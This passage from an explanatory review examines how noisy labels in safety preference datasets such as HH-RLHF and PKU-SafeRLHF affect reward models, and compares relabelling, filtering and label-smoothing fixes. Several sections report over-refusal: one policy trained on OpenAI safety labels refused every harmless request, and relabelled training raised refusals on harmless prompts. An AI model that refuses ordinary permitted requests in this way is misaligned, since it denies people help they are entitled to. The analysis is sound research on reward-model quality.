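With unlimited data, random flips below 50% wouldn't lower accuracy, since accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, but they would still distort the probabilities. Shen and colleagues found that as they flipped more labels, the probability the reward models gave to the chosen response moved towards 0.5, as the formula for q′ predicts. This happened at lower flip rates with HH-RLHF and LMSYS than with the other two datasets. They take this as a sign that the HH-RLHF labels were noisier to begin with.

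They also measured calibration, which is how well a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts predictions into bins by probability and computes

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |share that came true − average predicted probability|

Shen and colleagues entered each pair twice, once in each order. Otherwise every prediction with a probability above 0.5 would be correct, and only a model that was always certain and always right could score zero.

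For Llama2-7B-chat trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench examples, calibration error fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% of them flipped. The original model was probably overconfident. Suppose its average confidence in its choices was 95% but it was right 77% of the time, an error of 18 points. If training on flipped labels lowered its confidence to 66% and its accuracy to 74%, the error would fall to 8 points even though the model had become worse at choosing.

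A model that gives every response a 50% chance is useless, yet its calibration error on this test is zero. Calibration error therefore can't show whether a dataset is clean. If the original model had been well calibrated, the flips would have made it underconfident and raised its calibration error.

### What later experiments add

*Aligning to Illusions* repeated the flipping experiment in 2026 on all of HH-RLHF, with several training runs at each noise level. It used DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 points with 10% of the labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20%, 4.5 points with 30% and 17.4 points with 50%, which left it no better than guessing. At 30%, it had lost about a quarter of its lead over guessing, a better result than Llama2-7B's.

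The average score gap shrank much faster. It halved at 16.3% swapped labels for DeBERTa and at 32.6% for Gemma. The formula for q′ predicts that any gap should have halved by 25%, so Gemma's scores stayed more confident than its labels justified. Both halving points are approximate because the paper estimated them by fitting a smooth curve to five noise levels.

The small changes in accuracy understate how many test pairs the models order differently. With 30% of labels swapped, DeBERTa ordered 20.4% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels, but its accuracy fell by only 4.5 points. About 12% of the pairs must therefore have gone from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right. Some of these changes probably come from close pairs that any retraining could reverse.

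The scores also came to depend more on response length, with the correlation rising from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, the scores had shrunk towards zero, but longer responses still tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Random labels can't create a preference for length, so it must come from the network itself. A safety reward model with this preference could score a long set of dangerous instructions above a short refusal.

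A developer could easily miss errors on this scale, because a fall of 0.9 points is unlikely to prompt anyone to check the labels. Annotators may not notice them either. In another experiment in the paper, 50 people chose between two responses and then had to justify their choice, but were sometimes shown the response they had rejected. They noticed only 18 of 200 swaps. The paper also describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that affected which response was preferred in nearly half of the examples. People found it only by reading the data months after its release.

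Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained a newer and larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, on HelpSteer2, a general dataset in which annotators also grade how much better one response is than the other. They replaced some of the grades with random ones. A random grade favours the wrong response as often as the right one, so replacing 50% of the grades weakens the signal about as much as flipping 25% of the labels.

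| Grades replaced | Equivalent flip rate | RewardBench safety | RM-Bench safety | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 89.7% | 87.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 88.5% | 83.9% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 25% | 87.8% | 82.6% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 74.3% | 81.5% | 72.2% |
| All | 50% | 48.0% | 39.8% | 53.2% |

Safety accuracy held up better than the average until half of the grades were random. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that safety preferences have a clearer signal. This is plausible because a refusal is easy to tell apart from a harmful answer, but neither safety score shows whether over-refusal changed. Reasoning accuracy rose from 61.9% to 72.4% when the share of random grades increased from 50% to 75%, so differences of a few points in these results are weak evidence of a real effect.

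The same researchers tested what they call systematic noise, which moved grades one step up or down the scale, and found that it did little harm. This doesn't show that systematic errors like those in the medicine example would also do little harm, because each grade was equally likely to move either way, and a single step can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* tested larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. It reduced the severity levels in PKU-SafeRLHF to a high or low label for each response, flipped 20% of the labels and trained a small network on top of each frozen language model. With ordinary training, the average error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.268 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 0.253 for the 72-billion-parameter version.

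Most of that error may be shrinkage of the predictions toward 0.5. A network that sorted every response correctly but matched the rate of flipped labels exactly would predict 0.8 for one class and 0.2 for the other, so every prediction would be off by 0.2. A bigger language model can't remove this part of the error, because it comes from the labels.

### Are errors on close pairs worse?

*Aligning to Illusions* also repeated the HH-RLHF experiment with labels swapped only on the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps, and then only on the 30% with the smallest. Swapping the large-gap pairs left most of the signal intact, and DeBERTa ordered 23% of the test pairs differently from the original model. Swapping the small-gap pairs nearly destroyed the signal, and DeBERTa ordered 40% differently.

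This is surprising, because labels on near-ties carry little information, so reversing them should do little harm. When Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on such pairs alone, its accuracy was only about 50%, which suggests that the labels contain little to reverse. Reversing the labels on the clearest pairs should do more harm, because it would teach the model to prefer instructions for stealing a car to a refusal.

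Pairs that a small network scores similarly may often be clear to people, so their labels may contain more information than the score gaps suggest. The two conditions may also have been mixed up in the experiment. Until another team replicates the result, it is a weak reason to spend a relabelling budget on close pairs rather than on clear ones, where a wrong label produces the largest training updates.

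## Re-annotation and what it does to reward model accuracy

Re-annotation can undo the damage from wrong labels if the new labels are better. Relabeling the training set and training again produces a different reward model, while relabeling the test set changes only the existing model's score.

### Correcting the test set

Suppose a reward model orders a share a of the test pairs correctly, and a share p of the test labels is wrong. Suppose also that the wrong labels have nothing to do with which pairs the model finds hard. The model earns a point when it and the label are both right, and also when they are both wrong, so

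measured accuracy = a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p

If a model is right 90% of the time (a = 0.9) and 20% of the test labels are wrong (p = 0.2), its measured accuracy is 0.72 + 0.02, or 74%. A perfect model would score 80%. Correcting the test labels would raise the first model's score by 16 points without any change to the model.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

measured accuracy − ½ = (1 − 2p)(a − ½)

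When 20% of the test labels are wrong, every model's measured lead over random guessing shrinks by 40%, and so does the measured difference between any two models. In the following hypothetical example, training on corrected labels raises the model's true accuracy from 80% to 90%.

| | Tested on original labels | Tested on corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on original labels | 68% | 80% |
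| Trained on corrected labels | 74% | 90% |

The model has improved by 10 points. The gain appears to be only 6 points on the original test labels, so a noisy test set hides part of the improvement. Comparing the top left cell with the bottom right one gives a gain of 22 points, but more than half of that comes from changing the test labels. Zhu and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their main test of their cleaned HH-RLHF labels.

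Solving the formula for true accuracy gives a = (measured accuracy − p) / (1 − 2p). A measured accuracy of 70% means a true accuracy of 72% if 5% of the test labels are wrong, and 90% if 25% are wrong. Published error estimates for HH-RLHF cover that range, so a score on its original test labels is a poor guide to how good a reward model is.

All of this assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the workers' mistakes. A model trained on the same workers' labels may have learned their mistakes, in which case better training labels can lower its score on the old test set. In the earlier example about doses of medicine, the flawed model outscored a perfect one on the workers' labels, so a team that relabelled only the training data would conclude that relabelling had made the model worse.

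### CHH-RLHF

Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, used GPT-4 to relabel HH-RLHF because they wanted a more reliable test for the reward models that other researchers were using. They gave GPT-4 each pair four times and asked which response was better, or whether both were toxic or harmful. They then sorted the pairs into six categories:

- "Same": at least three of the four votes went to the original chosen response.
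- "Opposite": at least three votes went to the original rejected response. (The published definition repeats the one for "Same", which is clearly a slip.)
- "Vague": the votes split two against two.
- "Toxic": favouring the chosen response would mean favouring a toxic one.
- "Repetitive": the two responses are identical.
- "Empty": one of the responses is blank.

The team kept the "Same" pairs, kept the "Opposite" pairs with the label reversed, and removed the rest. They called the result CHH-RLHF, where the first C stands for "cleaned". In the table, "base", "rejection" and "online" refer to the phases in which Anthropic collected the data. The last column shows the share of the surviving pairs whose label GPT-4 reversed.

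| Part of HH-RLHF | Same | Opposite | Toxic | Vague | Repetitive or empty | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless test (base) | 799 | 485 | 903 | 116 | 4 | 38% |
| Helpful test (base) | 1,706 | 539 | 18 | 72 | 6 | 24% |
| Helpful test (rejection) | 1,764 | 827 | 19 | 104 | 32 | 32% |
| Helpful test (online) | 584 | 479 | 6 | 60 | 5 | 45% |
| Mixed test | 3,475 | 1,376 | 39 | 175 | 38 | 28% |
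| Training set | 51,714 | 20,938 | 634 | 2,368 | 602 | 29% |

The results for the harmless test set were very different from those for the others. Only 799 of its 2,307 pairs, about a third, kept their original label. GPT-4 reversed the labels of another 485, and the 903 toxic pairs make up 39% of the set. That is close to the 43.7% of chosen responses that Chehbouni and colleagues judged harmful when they read the training data, so two quite different methods lead to the same conclusion, that HH-RLHF workers often had no acceptable response to choose.

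The counts also suggest that the cleaned training set contains hardly any harmlessness data. The "base" and "rejection" rows of the helpful data add up to 3,470 same, 1,366 opposite, 37 toxic and 176 vague, which almost exactly matches the mixed test set, although Liu and colleagues describe that set as a mixture of all four kinds of test data. If it included the harmless pairs, it should contain hundreds of toxic pairs instead of 39. The training set has the same low share of toxic pairs (0.8%), and at 76,256 pairs it is less than half the size of HH-RLHF's. Apparently the team started from a smaller release that left out the harmless part. This is worth checking before using CHH-RLHF to train a safer model.

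### How far to trust GPT-4's corrections

The 485 reversed labels can't all be counted as crowdworker errors, because GPT-4 was told to "value the helpfulness and harmlessness equally", whereas the workers had only marked which response was more harmful. Suppose a user asks for a fake doctor's note, and one response briefly refuses while the other writes a convincing note and adds a warning. The worker correctly marks the note as more harmful. A judge weighing helpfulness equally might reasonably prefer the note, and reversing the label would then replace a correct harmlessness label with a wrong one.

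Liu and colleagues didn't use this standard consistently. When they later had people and GPT-4 judge finished policies, they ranked any harmless response above a harmful one and considered helpfulness only when both responses were harmless. Relabelling the harmless test set under that rule would have matched the meaning of its labels more closely.

Another problem is that the published template always puts the original chosen response first. Language models used as judges can favour a response because of its position, and asking four times in the same order repeats the bias. If GPT-4 could not distinguish two responses but picked the first one 70% of the time, it would confirm the original label on 65% of such pairs, label 26% vague and reverse only 8%. A bias towards the second response would instead reverse many labels for no good reason. Swapping the order for two of the four votes would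 have required no extra queries.

Even without any bias, four votes would miss most near-ties, because four fair coin tosses split two against two only 37.5% of the time. At that rate, the 116 vague pairs in the harmless test set would come from about 309 near-ties, and the other 193 would have entered the cleaned test set with a random label, making up 15% of its 1,284 pairs. GPT-4's votes on an identical prompt probably aren't independent, in which case even fewer near-ties would split evenly and more would enter the cleaned set.

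Human reviewers could have settled some of these doubts by checking a sample of the new labels. The team hired three postgraduates, who compared and scored the outputs of trained policies but didn't review GPT-4's corrections.

### The reward models on the cleaned test sets

Liu and colleagues then ran ten existing models on the cleaned test sets. Two are DPO-trained policies, which imply a reward as described earlier. The team also gives RewardBench safety scores for four of the models.

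| Model | Harmless, cleaned | Helpful (base), cleaned | RewardBench safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 45.3% | 66.1% | – |
| Pythia-1.4B | 53.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Pythia-2.8B | 57.8% | 60.1% | – |
| Pythia-6.9B | 73.6% | 71.4% | 59.4% |
| DPO-Pythia-2.8B | 50.7% | 34.5% | – |
| DPO-LLaMA-7B | 57.2% | 40.4% | – |
| Beaver-7B | 61.8% | 25.4% | 29.6% |
| Ziya-7B | 70.5% | 70.0% | 62.5% |
| Starling-7B | 75.8% | 79.5% | 88.6% |
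| Starling-34B | 77.3% | 80.5% | – |

Liu and colleagues conclude that some widely used reward models are barely better than guessing, and that researchers had been using them to judge other models without checking them. The second criticism is fair whether or not one accepts the new labels.

The low scores are harder to interpret, because the table doesn't include the same models' scores on the original labels, so nobody can tell how much the relabelling changed them. GPT-J's 45% on harmless pairs could mean that it is a bad model, or that it learned mainly from helpfulness labels, since Bai and colleagues found that such models do worse than chance on harmlessness. Beaver-7B's 25% on helpful pairs is stranger, because the same model scored 87.4% on RewardBench's chat section. A model that is wrong three times out of four has clearly learned something, so I'd suspect a reversed score or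 a mix-up between two versions of the model before concluding that it is useless.

Against the cleaned labels, a reward model that reproduced every crowdworker's choice would score 799 out of 1,284 on the harmless set, or 62%. Four of the ten models score higher, so they agree with GPT-4 more often than the crowdworkers do. This is an improvement if GPT-4's labels are correct about harm, but otherwise the models may share its mistaken preferences.

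That possibility matters most for Starling, the winner. The Starling developers describe their method as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), so an AI system, not people, supplied the preferences. Liu and colleagues don't say which system it was. If it was GPT-4, Starling learned from the same model that later labelled the test set, and part of its lead would come from that. Its score of 88.6% on RewardBench's hand-checked safety pairs suggests that the lead isn't only an artefact. Liu and colleagues also found that Starling-34B's scores followed human scores reasonably well, but they compared averages over fifths of each test set, which can hide many errors on single pairs.

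Liu and colleagues also trained policies on the original and cleaned data. They did not train a reward model on each dataset and compare the two, so their reward model results concern only the test set.

### Relabelling the training pairs with safety rules

Li and colleagues ran that comparison in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules* in 2025, using a language model instead of people as the new annotator. They replaced the vague question of which response is safer with a few narrow questions suited to each pair.

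GPT-4 first wrote 400 safety rules, and the researchers kept the 100 that overlapped least. One rule tells the judge to accept the response that "guards user privacy diligently". For each pair, they want the five rules on which the two responses differ most, with a bonus for rules that are relevant to the prompt. If ψᵢ is a response's score on rule i, between 0 and 1, the method picks the five rules with the largest values of

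|ψᵢ(response A) − ψᵢ(response B)| + γ × similarity(prompt, rule i)

Scoring every response on all 100 rules would be slow, so the team did it once for 63,000 pairs and trained a small model, the Rule Adapter, to predict which five rules would rank highest. Llama-3-70B then scores each response on only those five rules, and the response with the higher average becomes the preferred one.

In this example with invented scores, a user asks how to read a partner's private messages, and the method can pick only two of four rules.

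| Rule | Refusal | Instructions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards privacy | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Doesn't promote hacking | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Is simple and direct | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Has a polite tone | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The scores differ most on the first two rules, where the refusal beats the instructions by 0.95 to 0.20. Averaging all four rules would narrow the gap to 0.83 to 0.53, because the instructions score higher on simplicity and the two responses tie on politeness.

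Li and colleagues prove that picking the rules with the largest score differences gives the labels that carry the most information about the true preference. The proof assumes that the rules err independently of each other, and that a rule with a score difference d agrees with the true preference with probability σ(d). It depends mostly on the second assumption. If Llama wrongly scores a response 0 for privacy instead of 0.9, the error creates a large difference and makes the method more likely to select that rule. Some rules also have little to do with harm, such as preferring the response that shows "creativity and original thought", so the new labels don't measure harmlessness alone.

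The researchers drew samples of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and trained one reward model on the original labels and another on the new ones, keeping the texts the same. Both models apparently started from Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a strong reward model that the team names as the starting point for its main experiment. The table groups RewardBench's five safety subsets into the 490 prompts where the refusal should win and the 250 harmless ones where the answer should win. The last column, which is not in the paper, is the unweighted average of the two groups.

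| Training labels | Pairs | Should refuse | Should answer | RewardBench safety | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 90.8% | 96.4% | 92.7% | 93.6% |
| Original | 1,000 | 90.7% | 95.8% | 92.4% | 93.3% |
| Rule-based | 1,000 | 94.6% | 91.6% | 93.6% | 93.1% |
| Original | 2,000 | 91.1% | 95.4% | 92.5% | 93.2% |
| Rule-based | 2,000 | 95.0% | 90.4% | 93.5% | 92.7% |
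| Original | 5,000 | 89.8% | 94.0% | 91.2% | 91.9% |
| Rule-based | 5,000 | 95.8% | 89.6% | 93.7% | 92.7% |

At every dataset size, training on the relabelled data gives a higher official safety score than training on the original labels, by 1.0 to 2.5 points. Training on the original labels made the starting model slightly worse each time, lowering its score by 1.5 points with 5,000 pairs.

Training on relabelled data improved accuracy on prompts that call for a refusal and reduced it on harmless requests. With 5,000 relabelled pairs, the reward model scored the refusal higher on 26 of the 250 harmless prompts, compared with 15 for the model trained on the original labels and 9 for the starting model. Relative to the starting model, it got about 25 more items right where a refusal was the correct choice, most of them in the Do Not Answer subset, and 17 fewer right on harmless requests. The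 overall score still rose because RewardBench has nearly twice as many prompts that call for a refusal as harmless ones. If both groups count equally, models trained on the relabelled data score below those trained on the original labels at 1,000 and 2,000 pairs and above them at 5,000, and none of the six trained models scores higher than the starting model.

So a developer would probably choose the new labels only if they worried more about harmful answers than about over-refusal. The result doesn't show that the new labels distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones more accurately.

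The comparison also can't show that the old labels were wrong. Li and colleagues drew the pairs from the whole of HH-RLHF, and only about a quarter of that dataset has harmlessness labels. A sample of 5,000 pairs would contain roughly 1,300 harmlessness labels and 3,700 helpfulness labels, whereas the new labels for all 5,000 were based on safety rules. Even if every crowdworker had answered perfectly, the model trained on 5,000 safety labels would probably do better on a safety benchmark than the model trained on 1,300. Repeating the comparison on only the harmlessness pairs would remove this difference without requiring a new method.

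Each result also averages only two training runs, and on 740 items one point is about seven items. At 5,000 pairs, the 17-point gain over the original labels on the Do Not Answer subset is too large to attribute to chance, and so is the overall shift towards refusal. The half-point differences in the last column could easily reverse in a third run.

Li and colleagues also compared several ways of labelling a separate set of 1,000 synthetic pairs that had no human labels. Their method got a safety score of 95.1. Averaging all 100 rules got 93.9, having GPT-4 label the pairs directly got 93.4, and picking five rules at random for each pair got 93.3. Most of the lead again comes from the Do Not Answer subset, and the method again did worst on harmless requests (93.2%, against 95.4% or more for the others). This time the method still leads under equal weighting, but only by about 0.3 points over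 using all the rules. The method looks useful for pairs that are actually about safety, but less impressive than its first place on the January 2025 leaderboard suggests.

Another reason for caution about the annotator is that Chehbouni and colleagues also tried Llama 3 70B, to sort chosen responses into acceptable, unhelpful and harmful, and gave up because its output was too noisy. Scoring a response on one narrow rule may well be easier than sorting it into such broad categories, but it would be worth having people check these labels before anyone relies on them.

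### Relabelling by hand

There doesn't seem to be a published comparison of reward models trained on the original labels and on new human labels for the same harmlessness pairs, although one may exist in a less visible paper or inside a company. Chehbouni and colleagues labelled responses by hand, but they judged chosen responses one at a time and didn't compare the two responses in a pair.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) needed good human safety labels as a baseline for the new method in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. Their annotators had been labelling similar prompts under similar instructions for several months. For each of several thousand conversations, an annotator sampled four responses from a model and rated them from 1 to 7 according to detailed guidelines. If the request called for a refusal, a short apology with a plain statement that the model can't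 help got a 7, a rambling or judgmental refusal got less, and anything with disallowed content got a 1. Under the guidelines, the model should carry out harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as classifying a hateful text.

The first policy trained with these labels refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. It also got a perfect safety score, so that score alone would not have revealed the problem.

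The annotators had followed their instructions, which asked for varied responses but did not say how many of the harmless requests should include a refusal. Only a third of these requests included one. As a result, the data contained three times as many refusals rated highly as refusals rated poorly, and the reward model scored needless refusals almost the same as helpful answers. The safety data was only 1% of the reward model's training data, but it was enough to ruin the policy.

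Mu and colleagues repaired the data by hand. For every harmless request, they replaced one of the weaker responses with a refusal from a list of about 50, so that the reward model was trained on examples where a refusal ranked below a better response. The second policy no longer refused everything. In a human evaluation it produced no unsafe responses and answered 84.7% of the harmless requests, compared with 98.1% for a policy trained without any safety data.

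This is the clearest case of careful human repair changing a safety reward model, but it isn't re-annotation, because the team changed the responses and not the labels. Relabelling the same pairs couldn't have fixed the problem, because even perfect labels won't teach a reward model that refusals can be wrong if the dataset never shows a refusal losing. The same limit applies to HH-RLHF, where few pairs can show an acceptable response winning.

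Relabelling does fix other errors found at OpenAI. In one experiment, some annotators favoured responses to people at risk of self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no help to someone elsewhere. A rule about hotlines and a second pass over those pairs would correct this. Labels can also go out of date. Mu and colleagues had a reward model trained on older safety data, and it produced a policy that refused too much under the newer guidelines, though the labels may have been correct when annotators gave them.

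They also measured agreement, but only on what kind of response a prompt calls for. An automatic labeller agreed with the human annotators on 85% of the prompts it marked as harmless, 90% of those it marked for a firm refusal, and 96% of those it marked for a gentler one. The boundary of the harmless category was the hardest to agree on, even though the annotators had months of practice and a written policy.

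### Do careful people improve general preference data?

The best evidence that human re-annotation improves a reward model comes from outside safety. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets of all kinds. To work out which labels to trust, they had people check a small part and used those checks to guide language models in checking the rest.

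The process starts with a reward model and a set of pairs that people have verified. The researchers run the model on the verified pairs and look for more unverified pairs that resemble the ones it gets wrong. If the model gives the correct label a probability p, they fetch up to

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and k = 8(1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

similar pairs. A pair that the model gets wrong brings in eight more like it, while one that it gets right with 90% confidence brings in just one. Language models then label the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. They see the two responses in random order, which avoids the main flaw in the CHH-RLHF template. The team retrains the reward model and starts again, eight times in all.

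To find out what human checking contributes, the researchers varied how much help the annotators got. The same annotators checked three different sets of pairs, and the researchers kept the pairs that passed. The sets were about equally good before the check, since reward models trained on them had average scores within 0.6 points of each other across several general benchmarks.

| What the annotators had | Average score | Change |
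|---|---|---|
| No new data (starting model) | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for judging it | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a full checking procedure | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The second row roughly matches the information an HH-RLHF worker had, and its gain of 0.4 is smaller than the differences that already existed between the sets. A second opinion from someone with no better information seems nearly worthless, while the full procedure's gain is hard to dismiss. In a related test, having language models check the pairs without any human examples added only 0.1 points. The researchers think stronger models than they could afford might do better, and since the paper dates from July 2025, this is worth testing again.

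Liu and colleagues also tried the simplest kind of relabelling. They took pairs from the about 14 million that their procedure had discarded, reversed the labels, and put them back into the training data. The average score of their 8-billion-parameter model rose from 85.8 to 88.6, a striking gain given that reversing a label costs nothing. They didn't have the budget to check the reversed pairs, and they admit that some of the original labels were probably right. The larger training set might also explain part of the gain, but in another experiment, adding 12 million pairs with their original labels didn't improve on the starting model, which makes this less likely.

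It is unclear how much of this carries over to safety, because the averages also cover conversation, coding and mathematics. The separate safety results have no matching control. On one benchmark, where reward models pick the most harmless of several responses, the earlier Skywork model scored 56.8% and the new one of the same size scored 82.8%, but the new one had trained on hundreds of times as many pairs. On RewardBench 2, adding the reversed pairs raised the safety score from 96.7% to 97.3%, a difference of about three prompts out of 450.

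There is some reason to expect a smaller effect on safety pairs, because annotators can use a search engine to check whether a date is right or a program works, but not whether a joke about religion is worse than a rude refusal. The fuller instructions would help with safety pairs too, and the BeaverTails team's experience supports this. Looking things up would help mainly with pairs about medicine, chemistry or law.

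### What it would cost

Cost, the usual argument against relabelling by hand, is a fairly weak one for HH-RLHF. Liu and colleagues paid the postgraduates in the CHH-RLHF study $0.05 per item and expected each item to take 20 seconds, which works out at $9 an hour. At that rate, having three people label each of the 42,000 harmlessness pairs would require 126,000 judgements, which would take 700 hours and cost $6,300.

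Twenty seconds is little time to read a conversation and two responses, let alone consult guidelines. The last column of the table is therefore based on guesses of two minutes per judgement and $20 an hour.

| Plan | Judgements | At $0.05 each | Two minutes, $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 42,000 pairs, three labels each | 126,000 | $6,300 | $84,000 |
| All 42,000 pairs, third label only after a disagreement | 98,700 | $4,935 | $65,800 |
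| 5,000 training pairs and the 2,307 test pairs, three labels each | 21,921 | $1,096 | $14,600 |

The second plan assumes that the first two people disagree on 35% of the pairs. It gives the same majority labels as the first plan, since a third vote can't change the label once two people agree.

Money is better spent on careful annotators than on more annotators. If three annotators each independently mislabel 25% of pairs, their majority vote is still wrong on about 16%. One annotator with clear instructions who mislabels only 10% is more accurate, with a third as many judgements.

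A developer could save more by having people check only the pairs where a reward model disagrees with the label. Liu and colleagues at Skywork did something similar at the largest scale, keeping a pair without further checks if their reward model agreed with its label. If the model disagreed with a quarter of the harmlessness labels, three opinions on each of those pairs would cost about $1,600 at the lower rate. But people would not see the errors that the reward model shares with the crowdworkers, which do the most lasting damage.

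The third plan in the table would pay for the missing experiment. Researchers could train one reward model on the 5,000 original labels and one on the new ones, test both on the relabelled test pairs, and report results for harmful and harmless prompts separately. The annotators would need the written definition of harm and the "no difference" option described earlier. Even at the higher rate, the plan would cost less than $15,000, which is a small sum for such a widely used dataset.

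Some developers avoid relying on the labels, which costs less than re-annotating them. Mu and colleagues designed their rule-based rewards partly to avoid relabelling. A language model checks each response against simple statements, such as whether it contains a short apology, and a weighted sum of the results is added to the reward. When the safety policy changes, researchers rewrite the statements and refit the weights, which takes a few minutes on a laptop. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later stages of training, keeps 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF but does not train the policy on the dataset's responses or labels. The policy writes new responses, and one of the Skywork-Reward-V2 models scores them. The crowdworkers' mistakes therefore no longer reach the policy directly, but any mistakes in the Skywork model's training data still do.

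## Dropping, reweighting or softening doubtful labels

Relabelling means paying for a new judgement on each pair. A cheaper approach is to change how the reward model learns from the existing labels. A developer can drop a doubtful pair, give it less weight, flip its label without re-annotating it, or soften the label so that training no longer treats it as certain.

Softening, which machine learning researchers know as label smoothing, changes the loss to

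loss = −(1 − α) log σ(Δ) − α log σ(−Δ)

where Δ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and α is the assumed chance that the label is wrong. The push towards the chosen response then becomes 1 − α − σ(Δ). With α = 0 this is the ordinary loss, with α = 0.5 it pulls the two scores together, and with α = 1 it flips the label.

Suppose the network scores the rejected response 2 points above the chosen one, which is a reason to doubt the label. The table shows how strongly each treatment pushes the network towards the recorded choice.

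| Treatment | Push towards the chosen response | Where the push stops |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the label | 0.88 | Never |
| Halve its weight | 0.44 | Never |
| Soften, α = 0.3 | 0.58 | Gap of 0.85 |
| Soften, α = 0.5 | 0.38 | Gap of 0 |
| Drop the pair | 0 | – |
| Flip the label | −0.12 | Never |

Dropping, reweighting or softening a doubtful label is better than keeping it unchanged if the label is wrong, but slows or prevents the network's correction if the label is right and the network is wrong. The results therefore depend mostly on how well a developer can tell which labels to doubt.

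### Keeping only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response

If a dataset labels each response as safe or unsafe, a developer can keep only the pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) did this in *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* to train the safety reward model that scores a chatbot's replies in HARM, an automated red-teaming system. They started from a release of PKU-SafeRLHF with over 300,000 pairs and kept only the 51,166 mixed pairs, about one in six. In preliminary experiments, including pairs with two safe or two unsafe responses made the reward model worse on their own test set. When they read such pairs, they found little difference in safety between the two responses.

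The paper gives no figures for these experiments, so the size of the effect is unknown. The finding is still plausible, because rankings are less reliable than safe-or-unsafe labels, as annotator agreement in BeaverTails showed. The filter also suits HARM, which needed to distinguish safe replies from unsafe ones.

The finished reward model ordered 72.5% of Anthropic's harmlessness test pairs correctly, close to the 74.7% achieved by a Meta model trained on about a million private comparisons. This score is weak evidence about the filter's effect, because Zhang and colleagues also trained their model on 20,034 pairs of their own and on the harmless part of HH-RLHF, which has no safe-or-unsafe labels to filter by.

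Keeping only mixed pairs, which have one safe and one unsafe response, discards useful comparisons. Only pairs with two unsafe responses can teach a reward model that a fraud is worse than an insult. Losing pairs with two safe responses is more harmful. Annotators nearly always mark a plain refusal as safe, so a refusal in a mixed pair almost always wins. Mixed pairs therefore contain almost no examples of a helpful, harmless answer beating a needless refusal. The same gap made OpenAI's first policy refuse every harmless request. Anyone who filters this way should add back some pairs in which the helpful answer beats the refusal.

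### Ten reward models as judges of the labels

In HH-RLHF, a developer has to find the doubtful pairs another way. Wang and colleagues used their ten reward models, each trained on the same labels with the pairs in a different random order. For each pair, they averaged the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses across the models and called the result the preference strength. They treated pairs with a negative strength as probably mislabelled, those near zero as ambiguous, and the rest as normal.

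The pair in which "That's a tough one" was preferred to a paragraph of study advice has a strength of −5.86. A pair of similar follow-up questions about a running routine has a strength of 0.0027. A third pair, in which a refusal to give out a singer's home address was preferred to a response that provides one, has a strength of 9.16.

Training only on the strongest tenth of the data, which contains pairs like the third, did not produce the best reward model, even though GPT-4 agreed with nearly all of the labels at the top of the scale. On these pairs the training loss quickly fell to almost zero while the validation loss rose, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the network had learned surface patterns. A network can get most such pairs right by detecting a word like "illegal", without learning to judge borderline cases. Softening the labels helped here too, although they were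 mostly correct, because it kept the network's predictions from becoming extreme so quickly.

For the weakest pairs, the researchers tried flipping. Reward models trained only on the bottom tenth, or only on the next tenth, became more accurate on the validation set once those labels were reversed. They also tried adding a margin m to the loss:

loss = −log σ(Δ − m)

The network now has to score the chosen response m points higher before the push falls to 0.5. Wang and colleagues set m to the preference strength, so clear pairs get a large margin and close ones a small one. They print m outside the logistic function, where it would not affect training, presumably by mistake. A negative strength gives a negative margin, which weakens the push from a suspicious label. In the example at the start of the section, a margin of −2 would reduce the push from 0.88 to 0.50.

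They then trained policies with four versions of the reward model, and GPT-4-turbo compared each policy's responses with those of a policy trained with an ordinary reward model. The figures are percentages of wins, ties and losses.

| Change to the reward model's training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Margin on all pairs | 22 / 72 / 6 | 21 / 58 / 21 |
| Flip the weakest 10% | 66 / 24 / 10 | 20 / 60 / 20 |
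| Flip the weakest 10%, margin on all pairs | 59 / 35 / 6 | 28 / 56 / 16 |
| Soften labels with negative strength, margin on all pairs | 69 / 24 / 7 | 24 / 60 / 16 |

Nearly all of the gain in harmlessness came from flipping or softening labels. The margin alone mostly produced ties. Softening did about as well as flipping, which is useful when the list of wrong labels may be unreliable. Helpfulness hardly changed, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the pairs about harmful prompts contained more noise.

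These results also ease the earlier worry that some of the weakest pairs have correct harmlessness labels that the helpfulness data outweighed. If most of the weakest pairs were like that, flipping their labels should have made the policy more harmful. GPT-4-turbo instead judged it much less harmful, although nobody measured over-refusal.

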